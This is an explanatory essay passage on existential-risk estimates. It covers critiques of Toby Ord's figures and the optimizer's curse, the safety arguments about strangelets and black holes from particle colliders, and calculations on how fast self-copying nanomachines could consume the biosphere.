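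The reply is that a hazard can make others worse without being able to kill everyone itself. The Bulletin's board writes that the rise of autocracies is "not in itself an existential threat" but makes the other dangers harder to reverse. Except in the extreme cases, climate change may be the same kind of hazard. In the invented example, the shortages add 0.4 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war only because the warheads exist. If every country disarmed, the shortages would no longer add to that risk, although they would still kill people.

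The way hazards worsen one another is not a clear reason to rank climate change above AI either. The first consequence that RAND lists for AI is that it amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and the Bulletin's concerns about AI are mostly of this kind. To know whether these interactions would change the ranking, someone would have to estimate how much each hazard raises the risk from the others. RAND, the Bulletin and the Foundation describe many such links but do not quantify them.

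## The case that the estimates are too high or unfounded

RAND declined to rank its six hazards by probability because it had little confidence in any estimate. Other critics attack the published figures directly. Some say extinction is far less likely than Ord's table suggests, while others say nobody has good grounds for any figure, high or low. It is hard to hold both views, because anyone who calls an estimate a thousand times too high must have some idea of the right answer.

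*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord as saying that he means his numbers to show only "the right order of magnitude", but the critics doubt that the numbers are even that accurate.

### Much lower estimates

Vasco Grilo, who works as a contractor for a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters, has published some of the lowest estimates. For nuclear war, he multiplies three probabilities:

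1.31% (someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year) × 4.22% (the world then produces too little food) × 0.0001% (everyone then dies) = about 1 in 1.8 billion a year

Grilo puts the chance of a nuclear attack at 1.31% a year, which would make it about 73% over a century. His extinction estimate is so low mainly because he gives a global food shortage only a one in a million chance of killing everyone.

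Grilo then combines this result with an even lower one based on past wars. *Can a war cause human extinction once again not on priors* uses records of combatants' deaths from 1816 to 2014 to estimate the chance of a war killing the whole population at about 1 in 16 trillion a year. The geometric mean of the two results, which lies halfway between them in orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 170 billion a year. Grilo halves Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 per century and still finds it about 843,000 times as high as his own. Different definitions explain little of this gap, because Ord has said that indirect routes, such as a collapse without recovery, only about doubled several of his estimates.

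The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Grilo takes it from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That gives the chance that a species dies out in an ordinary year, not in one when the world's harvests have failed. Luke Oman, who co-wrote an influential study of nuclear winter, has guessed that a very severe nuclear winter would have a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of killing everyone. The annual risk becomes about 1 in 18 million if we use the top of Oman's range instead of one in a million and leave out the figure from past wars. This is still about 90 times lower than Ord's halved figure.

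Grilo's critics also think he is too confident in his model. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, and otherwise treats it as zero. The overall risk is then 1 in a million a year, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. To reach his figure, they would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that the higher estimate was wrong. Grilo replies that a model that predicts a high risk deserves little weight if it conflicts with the record of past wars. But nearly all of those wars took place without nuclear weapons.

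His estimates do not reverse Ord's ranking. He puts the risk of extinction from AI at about 0.001% a year until 2050, roughly a hundred times lower than Ord's figure but 1.7 million times higher than his estimate for nuclear war. He advises donors who want to prevent extinction to concentrate on AI. In 2025, RAND researchers also concluded that it would be extremely hard for AI to kill everyone, though they could not rule it out.

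In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines Ord's discussion of pandemics in *The Precipice* and finds no argument that leads to the estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists and huge stocks of smallpox, but does not mention how far it fell short. According to an expert whom Thorstad quotes, the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord suggests that states might develop a pathogen that threatens everyone as a deterrent, but some states already have nuclear weapons, which they can aim, unlike such a pathogen. Ord also asks what will happen when a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out nerve gas attacks, can create a pandemic. Thorstad replies that asking this is not an argument, and he denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity.

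Thorstad's main doubt, like Grilo's, is whether even a terrible disaster would end humanity. A thousand-page report for the US government on risky pathogen research modelled no death toll above 80 million, or 1% of the people now alive. Thorstad knows of only one confirmed case in which disease wiped out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thorstad that old weapons programmes are weak evidence of what biologists will be able to do in 2085, and that nobody can have evidence from 2085 yet. Other readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. One found that the claim rested on two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four experts. In one forecasting tournament, specialists put the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%, about a third of Ord's figure.

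Thorstad shows that Ord's evidence does not establish a risk of 1 in 30, but his argument is not evidence that the risk is 1 in 3,000. How much the missing evidence matters depends on what one assumes without it. Thorstad assumes that the chance of any particular event ending humanity is tiny until someone shows otherwise. Ord gives more weight to the technologies being new and having no safety record.

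On AI, Thorstad disputes an earlier step, the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are vastly more intelligent than people. *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises his paper, which argues that the hypothesis depends on poorly supported assumptions about growth. If he is right, there is less reason to accept Ord's 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. But AI could also overtake people gradually, through ordinary research. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that he wrote the paper around 2021, and that many people had since moved to arguments that do not need an intelligence explosion.

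### How ranking inflates the top hazard

There is also a statistical reason to expect the highest estimate on a list to be too high. Suppose the true risk is 0.25% for hazard A and 1% for hazard B. If someone overestimates A eightfold, at 2%, and estimates B almost correctly, at 1.1%, A heads the list because of the error. Overestimated hazards tend to move up the list in this way even if everyone is honest and careful. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

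In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) measures the effect by simulating a researcher who assesses 100 imaginary hazards. Most are nearly harmless, and risks ten times as large are ten times as rare. Each estimate is wrong by a random factor, which is no more than 100 in either direction about two thirds of the time. Over several thousand runs, the researcher overestimated the top hazard by a median factor of 60,000. In one run, the researcher estimated the top risk at 6.64% when it was really 0.00002%.

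The result depends heavily on the size of the errors, which titotal bases on the spread of answers in expert surveys. If errors were typically a factor of three, the margin Ord allowed for his own estimates, the estimate for the top hazard in the same model would be only about three times too high. As titotal also acknowledges, the assumed pattern of true risks comes from phenomena such as earthquakes and wars, where the pattern covers large and small events of the same kind. It may not describe the differences between nuclear war, AI and asteroids.

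The curse is still a good reason to doubt high figures for poorly understood hazards. A well-measured hazard, such as asteroids, is unlikely to be ranked highest by mistake.

### Probabilities without a basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI well enough to inform public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they see only three ways to justify a forecast to a sceptic. Forecasters can point to a record of similar events, as insurers do with car accidents. They can also use a reliable theory of how the event comes about, or ask to be trusted because they have forecast comparable questions well.

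Asteroid forecasts meet the standard. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should happen. They also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no equivalent basis for estimating the risk from AI. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The available theories don't show this either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't address loss of control.

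Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's record on ordinary questions is little help in judging their estimates of rare disasters. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except that they never go below 1%, so they overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters disagree on only 1% of questions, and their scores on those differ only slightly.

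Let ε stand for the 1% floor. Under a common grading rule called the logarithmic score, the better forecaster's average advantage is roughly ε². Luck blurs an average over N questions by roughly 1/√N. The advantage therefore shows only when:

1/√N < ε², which means N > 1/ε⁴ = 100 million questions

Under the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it takes about a trillion questions. A test made up only of questions with true probabilities below 1% would need far fewer, perhaps 10,000, but someone would still have to show that skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

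Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible and is wrong, which gives unsure forecasters a reason to estimate high. This argument comes close to claiming that extinction is unlikely, but nobody can tell how large the bias is without a reliable figure for comparison.

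The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and predicts that its effects will spread over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It argues that this leaves time to control AI through ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. A follow-up later that year explained that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. But this view also depends on a forecast about a technology without close precedent. If the effects came much faster, there would be less time to correct mistakes.

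### Deciding without an estimate

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments still have to decide what to prepare for, whether or not anyone gives them a number. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction by AI this century, whatever that risk is. Thorstad mentions $5,000 as the cost of saving a life through existing charities, so the same money could save 200,000 lives. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. The two uses of the money save equally many lives in expectation if the risk, p, satisfies:

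p × 1/100 × 8 billion = 200,000, which gives p = 0.25%

A government that accepts the other figures doesn't need a precise probability, but its choice between funding the programme and giving the money to the charities depends on whether it treats the risk as above or below 0.25%. Ord's 10% is far above that threshold and favours the programme. Grilo's estimate would come to about 0.1% if it held for a century, which favours the charities.

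Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, similarly argue that an insurer may need an exact probability, whereas someone setting priorities may only need to know which of two disasters is more likely. They also argue that a wide range of estimates doesn't justify ignoring a hazard. One study put the annual chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at between 0.001% and 7%, and they consider the high upper end a reason to pay more attention. But they agree that an overconfident figure can lead to a worse decision than no figure.

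In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, through policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. They also argue that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse, and that policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Some policies cannot work well both when the risk is negligible and when it is high. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone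 to download would disadvantage their users whether or not the danger is real.

### Misdirected effort and narrow values

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that because people have limited money, thought and capacity for worry, warnings about imaginary dangers take attention away from real ones. He adds that false alarms can be disastrous in themselves, with examples including the American missile build-up that followed fears of a nonexistent Soviet lead, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A long list of possible catastrophes may also convince people that trying to prevent any of them is pointless.

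Thorstad similarly complained on the podcast Into AI Safety that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, moved at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year from proven ways to save lives to AI safety. He also thinks the focus on extinction makes it harder to get funding for work on other harms, such as military uses of AI. The host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024, while private investment in AI was about $150 billion.

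Pinker's objection depends on a judgement of probability. Money spent on preventing extinction by AI is wasted only if the risk is low enough or the work is ineffective, and the break-even calculation includes both the level of risk and the effectiveness of the work.

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise how the field defines and studies existential risk. In a 2024 version, they argue that the field's most influential definitions come from a small group with unusual values, many of whom want a future with enormous numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings. Bostrom's typology counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which would put a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

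Cremer and Kemp also believe that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone favours speculative hazards. Climate change has been measured in detail, which makes it easier to argue that it would leave survivors. There is much less evidence about advanced AI, so it is harder to rule out a scenario in which everyone dies. They also reject Ord's sharp distinction between direct risks and "risk factors" that make other disasters worse, because they doubt that anyone understands societies well enough to draw it.

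The criticism of values weakens the broad definition of existential risk more than it weakens the ranking of extinction risks. The 2008 survey covered only deaths, and AI still tied for first place, although the respondents came from the same small field. Cremer and Kemp themselves think most people would agree that extinction should be avoided, and they recommend studying its causes separately from the ethics.

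Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people to help decide which risks are worth taking. Public deliberation could show how much danger people are willing to accept from a new particle collider, for example, but physicists would still have to work out whether a strangelet could destroy the Earth.

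## Could a particle collider destroy the Earth? Strangelets and micro black holes

The atomic bomb was the first experiment that physicists seriously checked for the power to end the world. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it, worried that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

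Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculation in 1946, the year after the first explosions, in report LA-602. They compared how quickly hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with how quickly it loses energy as fast-moving electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react.

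Even then, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. A bomb would have to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to that temperature, which was far beyond anything then planned. In a fireball that large, another process would remove even more energy.

The real margin was wider than a factor of 1.6 because the assumptions were exaggerated. The scientists still called for more work, since their argument was complex and had little experimental support. They gave no probability. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, recounts a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent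 could find no basis for this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

### How a strangelet could grow

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the strangelet controversy to the physicist Frank Wilczek, who was trying to calm fears that RHIC would make black holes but said it might produce strangelets instead. He considered a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story. Four physicists, including Wilczek, reviewed the danger for the laboratory.

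Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks and normally decay into them within about a billionth of a second. At very high density, this can reverse. Two quarks of the same kind cannot occupy the same state, so squeezing them together forces some into states of high energy. Turning some of them into strange quarks then lowers the total energy. This may happen inside neutron stars, the collapsed remains of large stars. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might have less energy than ordinary nuclei even without pressure. Ordinary matter could still survive, because a nucleus would become strange matter only if many of its quarks turned strange at the same moment.

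Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, identify four conditions for a disaster:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk without outside pressure.
- Lumps small enough to come out of a collision last at least a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to come to rest in the surrounding material.
- The stable form has a negative electric charge.
- A collision can actually make such a lump.

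A strangelet's charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, surround itself with electrons and behave like an odd heavy atom. A negative one would pull in a nucleus and absorb some of its protons and neutrons, which would make it positive. It would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. It would capture electrons faster as it grew, so its growth would be exponential, at least until the heat drove nearby material away. Jaffe and colleagues knew of nothing that would certainly stop this growth.

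They had reasons to doubt every condition. Searches had found no stable strange matter, and surface effects should make small lumps unstable. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks each have −1/3, so a lump with equal numbers of all three would be neutral. Strange quarks are heavier, so a lump should contain slightly fewer of them and have a positive charge. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that a strangelet that decayed quickly enough would disappear before starting a chain reaction.

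The fourth condition looks the least likely. In earlier experiments, particles leaving a collision sometimes stuck together, but each additional proton or neutron cut the yield to about 2%. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that each unit of strangeness would cut it to a further 20%. They considered a negative strangelet with the mass of 20 protons and 22 strange quarks. Nearly every collision makes a two-particle nucleus to start from, so the chance per collision is:

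0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which gives a total chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This estimate applies a rule far beyond the ordinary nuclei it was fitted to. But even if the rule understates the chance by a factor of a trillion trillion, the total would still be only about 2 in 100 billion.

Heat also works against strangelets, which would break up at some tens of billions of degrees, while these collisions exceed a trillion. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares making a strangelet in such a collision to making an ice cube in a furnace. This was the official safety review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was then completing near Geneva. It concluded that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions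 would spread the available protons and neutrons more thinly.

### How a black hole could grow

A collision between two protons in the LHC has about as much energy as a collision between two mosquitoes, but in a much smaller space. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, this is still nowhere near enough to make a black hole. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak by a factor of at least 10²².

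In some theories, space has extra dimensions curled up too small to notice. Gravity could then be far stronger at very short distances than at ordinary ones, and the LHC might make black holes smaller than a proton. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, report that most physicists in the field found this possibility fascinating but somewhat unlikely.

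Any black hole made by the LHC should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, because Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and lose mass. When CERN published its review, no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay. An object can decay unless a conservation law prevents it, and no known law would stop a black hole made from quarks from turning back into ordinary particles.

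Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if all of this were wrong. The black hole would start much smaller than an atomic nucleus, and it could absorb a nucleus only if its gravity overcame the electrical forces holding that nucleus in place. As it gained mass, it could pull in whole atoms, and eventually matter would flow into it like a fluid. Its growth would slow sharply once its reach exceeded the size of the extra dimensions, because beyond that distance gravity has only its ordinary strength. The extra dimensions are generally smaller in theories that have more of them, so the slow phase would begin earlier.

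### The cosmic-ray argument

Similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are protons and heavier nuclei from space, constantly strike the Earth, and some have far more energy than any particle in the LHC.

The LHC's design called for two beams of 7 TeV each (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts, the usual unit of energy in particle physics). The momenta of the two protons cancel, so the full 14 TeV is available to make new particles. When a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. If E is the energy of the incoming proton and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, the energy available for new particles is given by:

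(available energy)² ≈ 2 × E × m

The value of m is 0.938 GeV (billion electronvolts), and 14 TeV is 14,000 GeV. Therefore:

E ≈ 14,000² ÷ (2 × 0.938) ≈ 100 million GeV = 10¹⁷ electronvolts

Physicists have observed cosmic rays with a thousand times this energy. Ellis and colleagues count how many at or above 10¹⁷ electronvolts have struck the Earth by multiplying the rate per square centimetre per second, the Earth's surface area in square centimetres and its age in seconds:

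(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in total in its two main detectors over their lifetimes. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of more than 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, about a billion.

The argument is simplest for a third feared disaster, in which a collision shifts empty space into a lower-energy state and starts a bubble that expands at the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of heavy nuclei have occurred close enough for their effects to have reached us, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC. But this evidence is biased, because nobody could observe a region that such a bubble had destroyed. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrects for the bias and puts the risk at no more than one in a trillion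 a year.

### Closing the gap between fast and slow products

The comparison with cosmic rays has a serious gap for black holes and strangelets. The debris of a cosmic-ray collision keeps the momentum of the incoming particle. A 14 TeV black hole made this way would have at least 7,500 times its rest energy and move at almost the speed of light. The LHC could make the same black holes at much lower speeds. Most would still escape into space, but a few might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. So the Earth might have survived cosmic rays only because the dangerous products flew straight through it.

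An electrically charged black hole would slow down as it passed through matter, as other charged particles do. Most black holes would start with a charge because the quarks that formed them have one. Giddings and Mangano calculate that the Earth would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both have survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to be neutral. It would probably have to lose its charge through a quantum process closely related to Hawking radiation, and nobody had a consistent theory in which black holes lost their charge this way but did not emit Hawking radiation.

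Giddings and Mangano considered neutral black holes anyway. By a rough estimate, one would need to pass through about 3 million kilometres of rock to slow down. White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars like the Sun, are far denser than rock, with about the Sun's mass in a ball the size of the Earth. The same estimate gives about 1.5 kilometres for a white dwarf and less than a tenth of a millimetre for a neutron star.

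These stars would therefore stop black holes that would pass through the Earth. A black hole would also grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth, so one that could consume the Earth in 5 billion years would consume the star in about 260,000. Yet Giddings and Mangano list eight white dwarfs that are heavy enough to stop the black holes and have magnetic fields too weak to keep energetic cosmic rays away, and four of them are at least about a billion years old.

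Neutron stars have stronger magnetic fields, which reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. But many orbit an ordinary star. Cosmic rays can hit that star and make neutral black holes, and the magnetic field would not stop these from reaching the neutron star.

The table counts time as one dimension, so everyday spacetime has four. Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest plausible rate in the stars.

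| Dimensions of spacetime | Minimum time to consume the Earth | What would happen to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5, in the most extreme case | about 300,000 years | No white dwarf as heavy as the Sun would last more than a few thousand years |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | About the same as for 5 |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | Growth would consume a white dwarf within 80 million years |
| 8 or more | about 100 billion years | Growth would consume a neutron star within about 10 million years |

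The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable long before the times in the last row have passed. For five and six dimensions, where a black hole could consume the Earth much sooner, white dwarfs provide the main evidence of safety. The LHC's uneventful operation since 2010 adds little, because even the fastest growth would take thousands of times longer than that.

The result depends on what cosmic rays consist of. A heavy nucleus shares its energy among its protons and neutrons, so fewer of its collisions reach LHC energies. Giddings and Mangano allowed for this in their white dwarf calculations by assuming that cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei. Heavy nuclei would weaken their neutron star argument more, although high-energy neutrinos should also make black holes in neutron stars.

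The astronomical evidence on strangelets has more loopholes. The Moon has no atmosphere and its surface contains iron, so cosmic rays have been causing collisions between heavy nuclei there for billions of years. But a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar soil before doing any damage. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) instead considers cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and could leave slow strangelets behind. New stars would sweep these up and then explode. Astronomers see only a few stellar explosions per galaxy every thousand years, so the paper puts the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth quickly at no more than 1 in 50 million over ten years.

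That limit fails if strangelets last long enough to be dangerous on Earth but decay before they reach a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such scenarios contrived and relied mainly on theory. Later measurements at RHIC strengthened the argument based on the Moon, because the collider's particles had at least as wide a range of speeds as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. Some strangelets made on the Moon should therefore have been slow enough to survive.

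### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the RHIC physicists described their limits on the risk. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They later withdrew such remarks, which Kent had criticised, and tightened the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent was troubled that the US government had authorised the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

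Kent multiplied each limit by the world population at the time, about 6 billion:

- 1 in 100,000 × 6 billion = 60,000 expected deaths
- 1 in 50 million × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths

He argued that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a limit of 1 in 50 million was not reassuring by itself. Alvaro De Rujula, one of the physicists behind that limit, called the multiplication "absurd". But governments and insurers regularly multiply a harm by its probability, and De Rujula did not explain in his response why the method should fail for very large harms.

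For comparison, Kent took a British standard for nuclear waste, which treats a yearly risk of more than one in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. The same expected number of deaths across the whole population gives:

(1 in 1,000,000 × 5) ÷ 6 billion ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

He suggested limiting the risk to 10⁻²² a year if future generations count too. He accepted that the benefits of physics might justify a looser standard, but wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help set the standard in advance.

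Kent's figures of 60,000 and 120 are upper limits, and the risk could be zero. A limit from astronomy can be weak simply because too few comparable collisions have occurred. Jaffe and colleagues could therefore reasonably rely on theory, if the theory was sound.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord examined that condition before he wrote *The Precipice*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

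P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. Then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change it.

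A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but physicists have also made dangerous mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. The argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance that something in it is wrong.

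The arguments for collider safety have also changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticizes physicists for switching to new arguments as theory undermined the old ones. In 1999 they said that colliders could not make black holes. After theories with extra dimensions made this doubtful, they relied on Hawking radiation, and in 2008 they added the evidence from dense stars. In 2010 John Ellis, who had worked on CERN's review, called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". This history gives good reason to expect some errors in such arguments, but the 2008 work was an improvement because it assumed, for the sake of argument, that the earlier reassurances had failed.

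Ord and colleagues agree that separate arguments help. If the arguments from Hawking's radiation and from stars were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million. If the risk of disaster were still 1 in 1,000 when both failed, the total risk would fall from one in a million to about one in a billion. That is still about eight expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, far more than Kent's standard allows.

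The two arguments rely on largely independent physics. One concerns quantum effects at the edge of a black hole, while the other uses the observed ages of stars and the behaviour of gravity at distances where it is better understood. But the same small community of physicists developed and checked both, and Mangano also helped write CERN's review. A shared blind spot could raise the chance that both arguments are wrong above one in a million.

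The hardest number to defend is the chance of disaster if the safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues considered an example in which society accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths and the LHC argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flawed argument would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The physics offers some justification. Even if the white dwarf and Moon arguments are wrong, producing black holes would still require extra dimensions, and dangerous strangelets would still need a negative charge. Each disaster requires several unlikely things to be true at once, although nobody can turn that into a precise probability.

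The precise figure matters less for comparing hazards than for deciding whether to run a collider. Even a one-in-a-million risk would be only a thousandth of Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

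## Could self-copying machines consume the biosphere? Grey goo and mirror bacteria

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, nanomachines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, by putting atoms in place. He hoped they would transform manufacturing, but he also warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the gray goo problem.

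Self-copying machines could spread quickly because their number would double with each round of copying. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reproduces Drexler's estimate of how long one copy would take. He thought a machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The fastest bacteria divide in about the same time.

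Suppose the first machine weighs 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about as much as a small bacterium. All living things together have a dry mass of roughly 10¹⁵ kg, so the machines would have to multiply their mass by 10³⁰:

2ⁿ = 10³⁰, which gives n ≈ 100 doublings

100 × 1,000 seconds = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

After 25 hours they would have consumed only about 0.1% of the total. The other 99.9% would go in less than three hours.

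This calculation leaves out food shortages and predators, which have kept ordinary bacteria from doubling without limit for billions of years. In Drexler's own illustration of doubling, the machines float in a bottle of special chemicals and stop when the chemicals run out.

### What would slow the machines down

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world. The machines would need living matter as a source of carbon and energy, since rock contains little carbon and almost no usable energy.

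Machines that accidentally escaped from a single laboratory and drifted on the wind would need about a month to reach the whole planet. An attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut that to about six hours.

A shortage of sulphur could also slow the copying. Published designs for diamond-like machine parts contain much more sulphur than living things do, though a better design might need less. Waiting for enough of it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, which would stretch the 28 hours to about 47 days.

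Waste heat is harder to design around. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 million joules, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. He puts the mass of the living world, including its water, at about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. The last round of copying, in which the machines double for the final time, would then release up to:

100 million × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10²³ joules

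The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. With 4°C of extra warming, it would lose about 10¹⁶ more watts than usual. To stay within that limit, the machines would have to spread the last round over:

5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months

The faster the machines copy themselves, the more their waste heat warms the planet. The table shows Freitas's results for machines that give off as much waste heat as he expected and for machines a thousand times more efficient.

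| Average surface temperature | Shortest last round, 100 million joules per kg | Shortest last round, 0.1 million joules per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (about 4°C of warming in his simplified model) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | about an hour |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 1,700°C | 17 minutes | no longer limited by heat |

The calculation assumes that the last doubling takes 17 minutes, which would heat the Earth's surface to about 1,700°C. Diamond burns in air at roughly 600 to 800°C, so the diamond machines and the biomass they consume would catch fire before the surface got that hot.

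This limit depends on the machines wasting energy as heat. Drexler thought that near-perfect chemistry might reduce the waste heat to 0.1 million joules per kilogram, and heat would then barely slow them. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. After billions of years of evolution, living things still use about 38 million joules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

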